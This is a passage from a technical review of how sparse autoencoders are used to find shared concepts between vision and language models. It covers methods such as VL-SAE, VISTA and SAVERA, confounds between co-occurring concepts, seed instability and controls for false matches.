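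It is hard to decide which image tokens correspond to which words. A photograph may produce 576 image tokens while its caption has only ten words, and no single patch corresponds to the word "dog". Co-firing on corresponding inputs is therefore not clearly defined for individual tokens. Researchers can average the tokens of each kind to get one vector per image and one per caption, but this dilutes small objects. If a dog covers 29 of the 576 patches and its direction has strength 4 there and 0 elsewhere, its strength in the average is only about 0.2. Researchers can instead train on individual tokens and check afterwards whether the images and words that activate a latent have anything in common.

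Image tokens also change as they pass through the network. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied existing SAEs, trained only on text, to the image tokens of several models. In the early layers of Gemma 2, image tokens activated many more latents than words did, and the SAEs reconstructed them badly. The image tokens came to resemble text only in the final layers. In Llama 3.1 8B they never did, so a result from one layer or model may not hold for another.

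### VL-SAE: building a joint space first

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAE*, averaged the image activations and the text activations from layer 29 of LLaVA 1.5 and layer 26 of Qwen-VL, leaving both models frozen. Unlike CLIP, these models were not trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so the cosine similarity of the two averages may be a poor measure of whether the image and caption match. The researchers therefore first trained an auxiliary autoencoder on image-caption pairs from CC3M. It maps these averages into a new space, where a contrastive loss pulls true pairs together, and a reconstruction loss ensures that the original vectors can be recovered. The SAE is trained on vectors in this new space.

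VL-SAE has one encoding map for both modalities and encodes each input on its own. If c is the cosine similarity between an input and a latent's weight vector, the latent's score is

2 − √(2 − 2c),

which is 2 minus the distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. TopK then keeps the 256 highest scores. Shen, Sun and colleagues chose a distance because it obeys the triangle inequality, so an image's score and its caption's score for the same latent can't differ by more than the distance between the image and the caption. If those two have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the scores differ by at most 0.63.

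Plain cosine similarity has the same guarantee, although they argue that it doesn't. For vectors x and y of length 1, their cosine similarities with w differ by (x − y) · w, which can't exceed the distance between x and y. The distance score also rises whenever the cosine does, so with the same weights both would select the same latents, but they would activate them at different strengths. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.1 become distance scores of 1 and 0.66, so the active latents are much closer in strength, which may be why the distance score worked better in their tests.

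Each modality has its own decoder, so the decoders can supply the constant difference between images and text. That difference would otherwise encourage the modality split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in joint spaces.

To test the latents, Shen, Sun and colleagues collected the images and captions that activate each one most strongly and measured their similarity with a separate CLIP model. They compared this with the similarity between one latent's images and another latent's captions. For LLaVA, the results were:

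| Version | Same latent | Different latents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.209 | 0.190 | 0.018 |
| Standard SAE with auxiliary autoencoder | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.018 |
| Full VL-SAE | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.043 |
| VL-SAE without auxiliary autoencoder | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.005 |

Without the auxiliary autoencoder, a latent's captions fit its images hardly better than another latent's captions do. The full method more than doubles this difference, but it remains less than half the 0.099 that VL-SAE reaches on the largest OpenCLIP model. The language model was frozen, but most of the correspondence depends on a mapping trained on matched images and captions. LLaVA's activations must contain enough information for that mapping to work, but this doesn't show that LLaVA already represents images and words with the same concepts.

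Human judges also preferred VL-SAE. Ten people repeatedly chose the best of three latents. For LLaVA, they chose the one from VL-SAE 64% of the time, the one from a single standard SAE 36% of the time, and the one from a pair of separate SAEs 0.1% of the time. The separate SAEs could hardly have done well, because nobody had matched their latents.

### Does the shared code change what the model writes?

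Shen, Sun and colleagues also intervened on the models to reduce hallucination, here meaning mentions of objects that aren't in the picture. They added 0.9 times the image's latents to the text's latents, decoded the sum, and used the result to shift the activations of the text tokens. The model then picked each word using a weighted mixture of its scores with and without the shift.

POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. On its hardest set, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 83.6%, compared with 81.1% for visual contrastive decoding, an established method. Qwen-VL's rose from 82.3% to 86.1%. In a test on 500 images, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53.4% to 47.8%.

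These gains are useful, but the intervention changes hundreds of latents at once. It shows that the image code as a whole can improve the text, which could be true even if many individual latents stood for different things in the two modalities. It would help to run one control with the latents of an unrelated photograph and another that transfers the image information through the auxiliary autoencoder without the SAE. Reducing hallucination also doesn't require matched concepts. *SAVE* (2025) reduces it too, by steering along SAE latents selected for how well they indicate that the model is processing visual information.

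The effect on alignment is small for OpenCLIP, which already has a joint space. Adding the similarity of the codes to the similarity of the original vectors raised average accuracy on 14 classification datasets by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points when the best weight was chosen for each dataset. With one fixed weight, the two larger models gained 0.2 and 0.3 points.

### Structured sparse autoencoders: one latent per region

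Averaging also discards where things are in the picture. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) instead trains sparse autoencoders on individual tokens from layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing the model. The same encoder and decoder directions are used for image patches and words, and no term in the loss uses image-text pairs.

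An ordinary SAE treats each image patch separately. Liao and colleagues found that its latents often fire on only part of an object or also fire on the background, as when a latent for a park bench also fires on grass. They reasoned that this also makes the latent's meaning in text less clear, since both modalities share it.

The method first divides each image into regions. It treats two patches as close if they attend strongly to each other, averaged over all layers, and are near each other in the image. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest patches step by step. Attention has far more influence than position, and using position mainly helps remove stray patches.

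Training adds two penalties that use these regions. For each latent and region, let s be the square root of the number of patches in the region where the latent fires. (The penalties ignore how strongly it fires.) Exclusive sparsity adds up a latent's values of s over all regions and squares the total, which discourages it from firing in several regions. Group sparsity adds up s over all latents and regions, which encourages the patches of a region to use the same few latents. Suppose a picture has four dog patches and four grass patches, and two latents fire four times each. Leaving out the constants used for averaging, the penalties are:

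| Where the latents fire | Exclusive sparsity | Group sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One on all the dog patches, the other on all the grass patches | 8 | 4 |
| Each on two dog patches and two grass patches | 16 | 5.7 |

Both penalties favour one latent per region. A possible drawback is that exclusive sparsity also discourages a single dog latent from firing on two dogs in different parts of a picture. Liao and colleagues report that their SAE can distinguish individual people in a scene, whereas the ordinary SAE has a general latent for people, and they consider this an improvement.

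The baseline is an ordinary TopK SAE with 256 active latents. At layer 15, the structured SAE raised the overlap between latents and regions from 0.516 to 0.594, while using fewer active latents and explaining over 99% of the variance. But the regions used for scoring come from the same clustering that the penalties use, so much of this gain is what the SAE was trained to produce. Another measure, how far patches in the same region activate the same latents, fell in the ablation experiment from 0.199 for the ordinary SAE to 0.153 with both penalties, so by this measure each region's concepts became more scattered across latents.

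To compare images with words, Liao and colleagues had one language model describe what activates each latent in each modality and judge whether the two descriptions agree. They report the agreement only among multimodal latents, those with a description in both. Multiplying it by the share of latents that are multimodal gives the last column:

| Layer | Multimodal latents, ordinary → structured | Consistent among these | Consistent among all described latents |
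|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

The method improves consistency among multimodal latents at every layer, but at three of the four layers it reduces the proportion of latents that are both multimodal and consistent. The improvement could come partly from poorly matched latents no longer firing for one of the modalities, which would make the dictionary cleaner but not more shared.

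Even in the structured SAE, about two thirds of the multimodal latents fail the consistency test. One fires on images of pug faces and on the word "umpire". Passing images and words through the same layers and encoding map therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent has one meaning. Even for the latents that pass the test, there is no causal evidence, because none of the main experiments changes a latent to see how the model's output responds.

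### SAVERA: training an interface to agree

VL-SAE and the structured SAE both fit a dictionary to a fixed multimodal model, which leaves the model's activations unchanged even if the dictionary describes them badly. The other approach is to train part of the system so that its activations suit the dictionary, which makes shared latents a design goal.

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, used this approach to connect DINOv2 with Vicuna, a text-only language model. Both stay frozen. The new components between them learn from CC3M image-caption pairs, and they handle three streams:

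- The vision stream contains DINOv2's patch features.
- The bridge stream starts from the vision latents, which a small nonlinear network converts into a form that Vicuna can use.
- The text stream contains Vicuna's activations for the caption.

All three streams use the same encoding map, with 16,384 latents, but each has its own decoder. The bridge decoder's output serves as the image tokens for Vicuna. Instead of TopK, the encoding map uses a soft gate. For a latent with score s, the value is

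z = σ((s − θ)/τ) × log(1 + eˢ),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold θ is learned, and the temperature τ falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, which makes the gate sharper. With θ at 1 and τ at 0.1, a score of 1.3 gives a value of about 1.47, while a score of 0.7 gives only 0.05. Extra penalties push the number of open gates towards 64.

Training aligns the bridge and text streams at two levels. For whole inputs, it pushes each image's bridge code towards its own caption's code and away from other captions' codes. For individual latents, it samples 512 and records their scores in both streams over many image-caption pairs. It then pushes the correlation between each latent's bridge and text scores towards 1 and its correlation with other latents towards 0.

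Lee and colleagues used correlations like these to find which latents correspond in two finished dictionaries. SAVERA makes such correlations a training target, so a high correlation between bridge and text afterwards would mainly confirm that training had worked. It wouldn't be evidence that DINOv2 and Vicuna had already converged. Neither model's weights change, but training aligns the output of a new network with text, and DINOv2's own features can remain quite different.

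That network also makes some visual information harder to recover. Classifiers scored 76.1% on spatial relations using the vision stream but 65.5% using the bridge. On object recognition, they scored 66.6% and 59.8%, respectively. Shen, Shi and colleagues therefore added a second module that combines both streams, guided by the user's prompt, and corrects the image tokens before they reach Vicuna.

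The complete system writes better captions than the connectors Shen, Shi and colleagues compared it with. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 0.562, against 0.511 for the best alternative. On POPE, it scored 82.9% against 73.9%. The shared encoding map accounts for a modest part of the improvement. Removing it lowered CIDEr to 0.538, still above every alternative, while removing the correction module lowered it to 0.501. The researchers also intervened on the vision stream, both globally and in selected places, to assess how much the original visual features contribute to the text. These interventions test the use of visual information, not whether a latent means the same thing in both modalities.

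### VISTA: making image tokens fit a text dictionary

Kravets and colleagues also keep the dictionary fixed. Their method, VISTA, takes a frozen vision encoder, a frozen language model and an SAE already trained on that model's text activations. It trains only a linear projector, first on captioned images and then on questions and answers about images. To the usual text-prediction loss, it adds a penalty for the text SAE's error in reconstructing image tokens in the first five layers. Training therefore imposes the sharing on the representation itself, by pushing the projector to produce image tokens that the text dictionary can describe.

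The matching rate rose threefold on average with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B. To compute it, Kravets and colleagues take the three latents that the image tokens activate most strongly at a layer, and show their existing text labels to another language model along with the image. The layer counts as a match if at least one label describes something visible. The test is lenient because a common label such as "people" would fit many photographs. Scoring the same labels against unrelated images would show how often that happens. The rate was similar on 500 images from a collection with very different visual styles, so the projector hasn't just learned the look of its training photographs.

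The extra term doesn't directly reward correct labels, so a projector could satisfy it by mapping dog patches to any embeddings the text SAE reconstructs well, even ones that activate latents for cars. The text-prediction loss discourages this because the frozen language model has to produce "dog" from those embeddings. The rise in matching therefore suggests that latents learned from text can represent visual content in a form the language model can use, once a projector has learned to supply it.

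Steering gives stronger evidence. On 100 COCO photographs, Kravets and colleagues selected the image tokens inside an object's bounding box and either subtracted the text SAE's direction for that object or added the direction for another. A language model then scored the new description from 0 for failure to 2 for a clean change:

| Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
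| Same steering, projector trained without the SAE term | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best SAE trained on CLIP's vision encoder | 1.06 | 0.99 |

In one example, replacing "cat" with "dog" changed the model's description from a cat on a couch to a dog on a couch. Removing "cat" made the model describe a person sitting there, apparently because it substituted something plausible for the cat.

The second row suggests that the text directions had little effect on image tokens until training made the two correspond, at least in the first three layers of Gemma, where the steering took place. However, the steering strength was the same for both projectors. If image tokens are much longer vectors without the SAE term, the same steering would affect them less, which could explain part of the difference. Adjusting the strength separately for each projector would show whether it does.

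VISTA's performance also depends on the vision encoder. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, it scored only 0.40 on removal and 0.18 on replacement. Kravets and colleagues found that the image token that most strongly activates an object's latent lies inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. As a result, changing the patches that cover a cat often has no effect on what a CLIP-based model writes about the cat.

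Making image tokens fit the text dictionary had mixed effects on performance. With DINOv2, accuracy on GQA, a visual question-answering test, fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for Gemma-2-2B but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama. Without the SAE term, the text SAE reconstructed Llama's image tokens badly at every layer, yet Llama still answered 77% of POPE's questions correctly. A language model can evidently use visual information that its text dictionary doesn't capture, so a low matching rate is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept.

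## What would the measurements show if nothing were shared?

Two models can appear to share a concept when each has a different concept and the two usually occur together. Suppose model A represents dogs but not grass, and model B represents grass but not dogs. Each occurs in 10% of images, and grass appears in 80% of dog images. Every 100 images then divide like this:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
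| Dog | 8 | 2 |
| No dog | 2 | 88 |

Suppose also that a shared dictionary has a latent that fires at strength 1 on dogs in model A and on grass in model B. The correlation between its activations in the two models is (0.08 − 0.1²)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.78. Squaring this gives the R² of the best linear prediction, so the latent computed from A explains about 60% of the variance along B's grass direction. Its co-fire proportion is 80% in both models, and its firing entropy is 1 because it fires equally often in each.

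These scores are high even though the latent represents no common concept. Of the 1,000 most important latents that Thasarathan and colleagues examined, only about 100 co-fired more than half the time, although co-firing required a latent to fire in three models at once.

SPARC's label comparison could miss the problem too. Suppose the labels record both dogs and grass. Of 50 typical images that activate the latent in A, all 50 contain dogs and 40 contain grass. Of 50 for B, 40 contain dogs and all 50 contain grass. The Jaccard similarity is then (40 + 40)/(50 + 50), or 0.80, which happens to equal SPARC's reported average. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues raise this objection to universal SAEs, whose aligned latents they say might be "merely correlated but distinct".

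The difference shows only in the four images in a hundred that have a dog indoors or grass without a dog. A latent that meant "dog" in both models would fire in both on a dog on a sofa, and in neither on an empty lawn. If a researcher collected a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of dog and grass, present or absent, the co-fire proportion would fall to 50%, the chance level when each concept appears in half the images. R² would fall from 0.60 to −0.68 if B's decoder direction for the latent is 0.8 times its grass direction, where 0.8 is the best multiple for the original images.

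### Why training merges them

In a simplified universal SAE with squared error, we can calculate how much it costs to merge dogs and grass. Let p be the frequency of each concept, and let q be the share of its images in which the other is missing. With two latents, the dictionary reconstructs each model perfectly from its own activations and predicts the other model's concept at strength 1 − q. With one latent, all four reconstructions have to use the same strength, and the best compromise is 1 − q/2. Adding up the errors from encoding A and from encoding B, the merged latent costs an extra

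pq².

In the example, merging adds an error of 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004, but frees a latent. If that latent represents a concept of strength 1 that only one model has, it removes an error equal to the concept's frequency. Using the latent for any such concept that appears in more than 0.4% of images therefore reduces the error more than keeping dogs and grass separate. If grass appeared in 98% of dog images, the error from merging would be a hundred times smaller, and the threshold would drop to 0.004% of images. A small dictionary will merge the concepts, but a large one may have enough latents to keep them separate.

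When q is zero, more data of the same kind doesn't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that a reconstruction objective can't reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

Even with enough latents, an SAE may miss the rare features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 0.0003% to 6%. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining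 about two thirds of the variance.

### How far two dictionaries of one model agree

Dictionaries trained separately don't merge concepts in this way, but two of them can differ a lot even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. When they extended the comparison to nine random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend as they added seeds suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were compared.

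The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lower it, and longer training raises it. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty had higher overlap than TopK SAEs, the type that universal SAEs and SPARC use. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had reported overlaps above 90%.

The training recipe can greatly affect how reproducible an SAE is. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on several language models and on pruned versions of those models, which had some weights removed. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a mutual nearest neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. No single reproducibility figure applies to all SAEs, so each comparison between models needs its own.

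Some unmatched latents have a recognizable meaning. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description was right 86.5% of the time about which passages activated the latent. The latent's partner in another run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

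A cosine threshold can also reject good matches. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used sparse coding, an older way of finding dictionaries, and compared three seeds. One text latent had cosine similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79 with its partners from the other two seeds, but the passages that most strongly activated all three showed the same pattern. This is a selected example, so we don't know how often it happens.

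Seed instability sets a practical ceiling on agreement between models. Suppose model B is an exact copy of model A except that its activation space has been rotated. If two SAEs trained on A from different seeds match 42% of their latents, we shouldn't expect an SAE trained on A and another trained on B to match more than that. A 35% match between two real models would then be about five sixths of the ceiling, and it would be wrong to conclude that 65% of their concepts differ. This holds only if both comparisons use the same type of SAE, amount of training and matching rule. Because cosine similarity means little between separately trained models, both comparisons have to match latents by their activations.

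The ceiling is an average, and individual latents can be much more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate the probability that each latent reappears in a new run. Suppose five independent SAEs trained on another model all lack a latent that has a 90% chance of reappearing. If the models were equivalent, this would happen only once in 100,000 times. For a latent with a 20% chance of reappearing, it would happen about a third of the time, so its absence would be very weak evidence that the models differ.

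### Making dictionaries more stable

A more stable SAE would raise the ceiling. In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere, and *Archetypal SAE* reports that small changes to the dataset can change the dictionary significantly. To reduce this instability, it makes every decoder direction a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the data consist of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), an archetypal dictionary could contain (1, 1), which is halfway between the first two, but not (−1, 3), which lies outside the triangle they form. In tests of five existing dictionary methods on four vision models, traditional methods were more stable than SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well. The archetypal constraint was meant to combine both advantages.

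*Aligned Training* (2026) instead requires the dot product of each latent's encoding weights and decoder direction to equal 1, which leaves fewer equivalent solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents trained this way with different seeds were more similar to each other throughout training than standard ones were. The similarity measure is somewhat lenient, because several latents in one SAE can have the same nearest neighbour in the other.

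We need to know that the runs started from different directions before we credit a constraint with greater stability. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs for the archetypal dictionaries did not. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier report of matching latents in adjacent layers depended on the shared seed.

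### Agreement between separately trained dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for agreement between language models without any joint training. This is a later version of their study of matched latents. They ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then discarded three kinds of pairs:

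- pairs that respond to punctuation, padding and similar tokens
- pairs whose five strongest activations have no keyword in common
- pairs in which several latents have the same partner

Usually about 20% of the pairs survived.

The next step tests whether the surviving latents have the same geometric arrangement in both models. SVCCA finds linear combinations of the two sets of decoder directions that correlate across the pairs, and averages the strongest correlations. RSA computes the distances between latents within each model and correlates the two lists of distances. Neither score changes if one model's space is rotated. For the baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random and computed the scores again.

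Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The matched latents are therefore much more similar than chance would explain. But the low RSA suggests that their overall arrangement is only loosely similar. SVCCA can still be high because it can pick out the combinations that agree best.

A stricter baseline shuffles latents only within a group of related concepts, so that a latent for "hour" might get a partner for "decade". The SVCCA scores were:

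| Concept group | Pythia 70M and 160M, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and 2 2B, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Even within a group, it matters which latent is paired with which, except for countries in Gemma, where there are only 21 latents and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Shuffled scores are higher for small groups like emotions because chance correlations are easier to find among a few dozen latents than among hundreds, so a baseline is necessary.

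This is some of the best evidence for sharing that doesn't depend on a joint objective. The matching uses only activations and the scores use only decoder directions, so a random false pair should lower the scores. However, the result applies only to the pairs that passed the filters, about a fifth of the total, and one filter already required a common keyword. The models in each comparison also come from the same family and have the same tokenizer, so we can't assume that a vision model and a language model would agree as closely.

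Shuffling can't rule out the possibility that matched latents represent different but correlated concepts, either. Bangachev and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the sparse features of different models are independent. If a dog latent in one model and a grass latent in another had a correlation of 0.78, we would easily reject that hypothesis, even though the models had no concept in common.

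### Latents in untrained networks

Models can also have matching latents because they receive the same input. Suppose two networks with random weights each convert the word "cat" into a fixed vector. The vectors will differ, but each network can have a latent that fires on "cat" and nothing else. The two latents will always fire together, even though neither network has learned anything about cats.

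In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent, then judge from the description alone which highlighted words activated it. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed any consistent connection between words and activations.

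Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network's activations might have a sparse code. The first is that language may already be made of sparse parts, which a random network preserves. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = zD, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives zDW, which has the same sparse code z with different directions, DW. The second is that random networks may make their inputs sparser. Experiments with artificial data gave some support to both explanations.

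Several results do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Most importantly, latents in random networks tend to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks respond to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

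Simple latents in a shared dictionary are weak evidence of convergence. Thasarathan and colleagues found universal latents for yellow and blue, but all three models receive those colours in their input pixels, and untrained vision models might produce similar latents. The latents for dogs' faces without the eyes, or for bolts of any material, are harder to explain this way. Training the same universal SAE on randomly initialised versions of the three models would show which kinds of latents require learning.

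Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison by restricting the SAE instead of the model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they froze the decoder directions or the encoding weights at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

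The last of these constraints still lets a direction partly align with a real concept, because a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the concept (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The result is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than it would be if every direction had been purely random. But it shows that a dictionary can work well while staying close to its starting directions, which is another reason to use different seeds when measuring agreement.

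### What a linear map achieves without a dictionary

Cross-reconstruction also needs to be compared with a linear map between the models. If a single matrix can predict model B's activations from model A's, then predicting them with a shared dictionary is only weak evidence that the models share individual concepts.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested such maps between language models trained separately on different languages. Without a map, the nearest neighbor was the right match only 0.2% of the time. A single Procrustes rotation of one model's activations onto the other's raised accuracy to 88.7%. More flexible maps reduced the squared error further, from 0.689 to about 0.45, but were worse at finding the right match. A higher R² therefore doesn't always mean a better correspondence.

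A linear map can replace joint training. For example, McCann rotated the activations of other Pythia-70m runs so that one run's SAE could reconstruct them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, across nine runs, each rotation was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. For models with different numbers of dimensions, researchers could use a general linear map instead of a rotation. If this worked as well as a jointly trained dictionary, the joint objective would be unnecessary for prediction.

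### Which controls would catch a false match?

These results call for at least five controls. The last column shows what each would find for the latent that means "dog" in one model and "grass" in the other:

| Control | What it checks | Result for the dog-grass latent |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Whether the score depends on corresponding inputs | Co-firing falls from 80% to 10%, so the latent still looks shared |
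| Untrained models | Whether the input alone could produce the latent | Probably no such latent, so it still looks learned |
| Direct linear map | Whether the dictionary predicts more than a matrix does | Both reach an R² of about 0.60 |
| Single-source encoding at test time | Whether each stream can activate the latent alone | Co-firing stays at 80% |
| Held-out domains | Whether the latent means the same in new contexts | Co-firing falls to chance if dogs and grass are unrelated there |

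Only the held-out domain exposes the false match directly, but the other controls are still needed because they catch different errors. Shuffled pairs would be especially useful for methods with joint encoding, such as SPARC. If Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues retrained SPARC with every photograph matched to a random caption, any remaining label agreement would come from the forced selection of latents.

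A shuffled control has to repeat every selection step in the real analysis. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) searches for the pair of layers with the highest agreement between two models, and uses permutations to correct the scores for chance. Matching each latent with the best of thousands of candidates can also produce high scores by chance, so researchers should match the latents again after each shuffle.

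Published work on shared dictionaries includes several of these controls, spread across different papers. Thasarathan and colleagues used single-source encoding, compared their decoder directions with random vectors, and tested two new image collections. They reported no control with shuffled pairs, untrained models or a direct linear map. Zhu and Luo later added a linear comparison for the same three models, and Ognev and colleagues tested SPARC with one model selecting the latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate map between language models for their exclusivity score.

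Dhimoïla et al. and Lee et al. used artificial data with known directions, but neither test includes different concepts that merely tend to occur together. Lan et al., who didn't train a shared dictionary, used a randomised Pythia model as a comparison in addition to shuffled pairs.

The held-out test by Thasarathan and colleagues comes closest to what the dog-grass example requires. The R² values they report for textures and portraits measure how well each model's activations are reconstructed from its own latents, so they wouldn't reveal a mismatch between models. Their appendix repeats the firing measurements, and they describe the trends as consistent with ImageNet. But on textures, the distribution of firing entropy has a third peak, absent on ImageNet, of latents that fire in a single model.

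Latents that merge concepts would produce a peak at an entropy of 0 if those concepts stopped occurring together in a new setting. Rare firing would also produce one, since a latent that fires three times in one model and never in the others has an entropy of 0. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take the latents that co-fired most often on ImageNet, keep those that also fire often on textures, and check whether they still co-fire there.

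## Do vision and language models converge when no shared dictionary is used?

A shared dictionary can merge things that merely occur together, so it helps to look for convergence with methods that train no dictionary. The best-known ones check whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. They need paired data only to measure the agreement, so the pairs can't create it.

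### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, modalities and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The paper argues that this convergence should increase with scale because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions.

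They also describe one form the shared model could take. In an idealised world where every observation fully determines the event behind it, they show that certain contrastive models learn dot products equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is high when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. If dogs and grass each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 8%, their pointwise mutual information is log 8, or about 2.1. Images and texts record the same events, so both models would arrive at the same values. On this account, the models converge on how often things occur together, and those same co-occurrences can make a dictionary confuse dogs with grass.

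Huh and colleagues test the hypothesis with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each image-caption pair, they find the k images closest to the image in the vision model and the k captions closest to the caption in the language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all pairs. Rotating either model's activations does not change the score.

Suppose a vision model places five photographs along a line, with the beagle at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the bus at 10 and the tram at 11. A language model places their captions with the wolf at 0, the cat at 2, the beagle at 3, the bus at 11 and the tram at 12. For k = 2, the neighbours are:

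| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | beagle, cat | cat, beagle | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | wolf, beagle | beagle, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Bus | tram, cat | tram, beagle | 1 of 2 |
| Tram | bus, cat | bus, beagle | 1 of 2 |

For k = 2, the score is 0.8, and the chance level is k/(n − 1), or 0.5. For k = 1, where the chance level is 0.25, the score falls to 0.4 because the models differ on which animal is closest to which. When k is large relative to the collection, separating animals from vehicles is enough for a high score.

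### The original result

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10, and took the best score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models such as DINOv2. More detailed captions also raised the score. But the highest score was only 0.16, compared with a chance level of about 0.01, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences.

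CLIP's vision encoders matched language models more closely than the other vision models did, but less closely after fine-tuning on image classification. CLIP was trained to align images with text, so this agreement isn't evidence that vision and language models converge on their own. Pairs like DINOv2 and Llama are more informative because each model learned from a single modality.

### Calibrated baselines

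Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two problems in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Measures such as CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another, give unrelated models a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs to choose from. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so they can score higher than smaller ones without being better aligned.

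The remedy is to shuffle the pairs, repeat the whole calculation including the search over layers, and find the threshold t that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − t)/(1 − t), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below t. For example, if s = 0.16 and t = 0.02, the calibrated score is 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on overall geometry.

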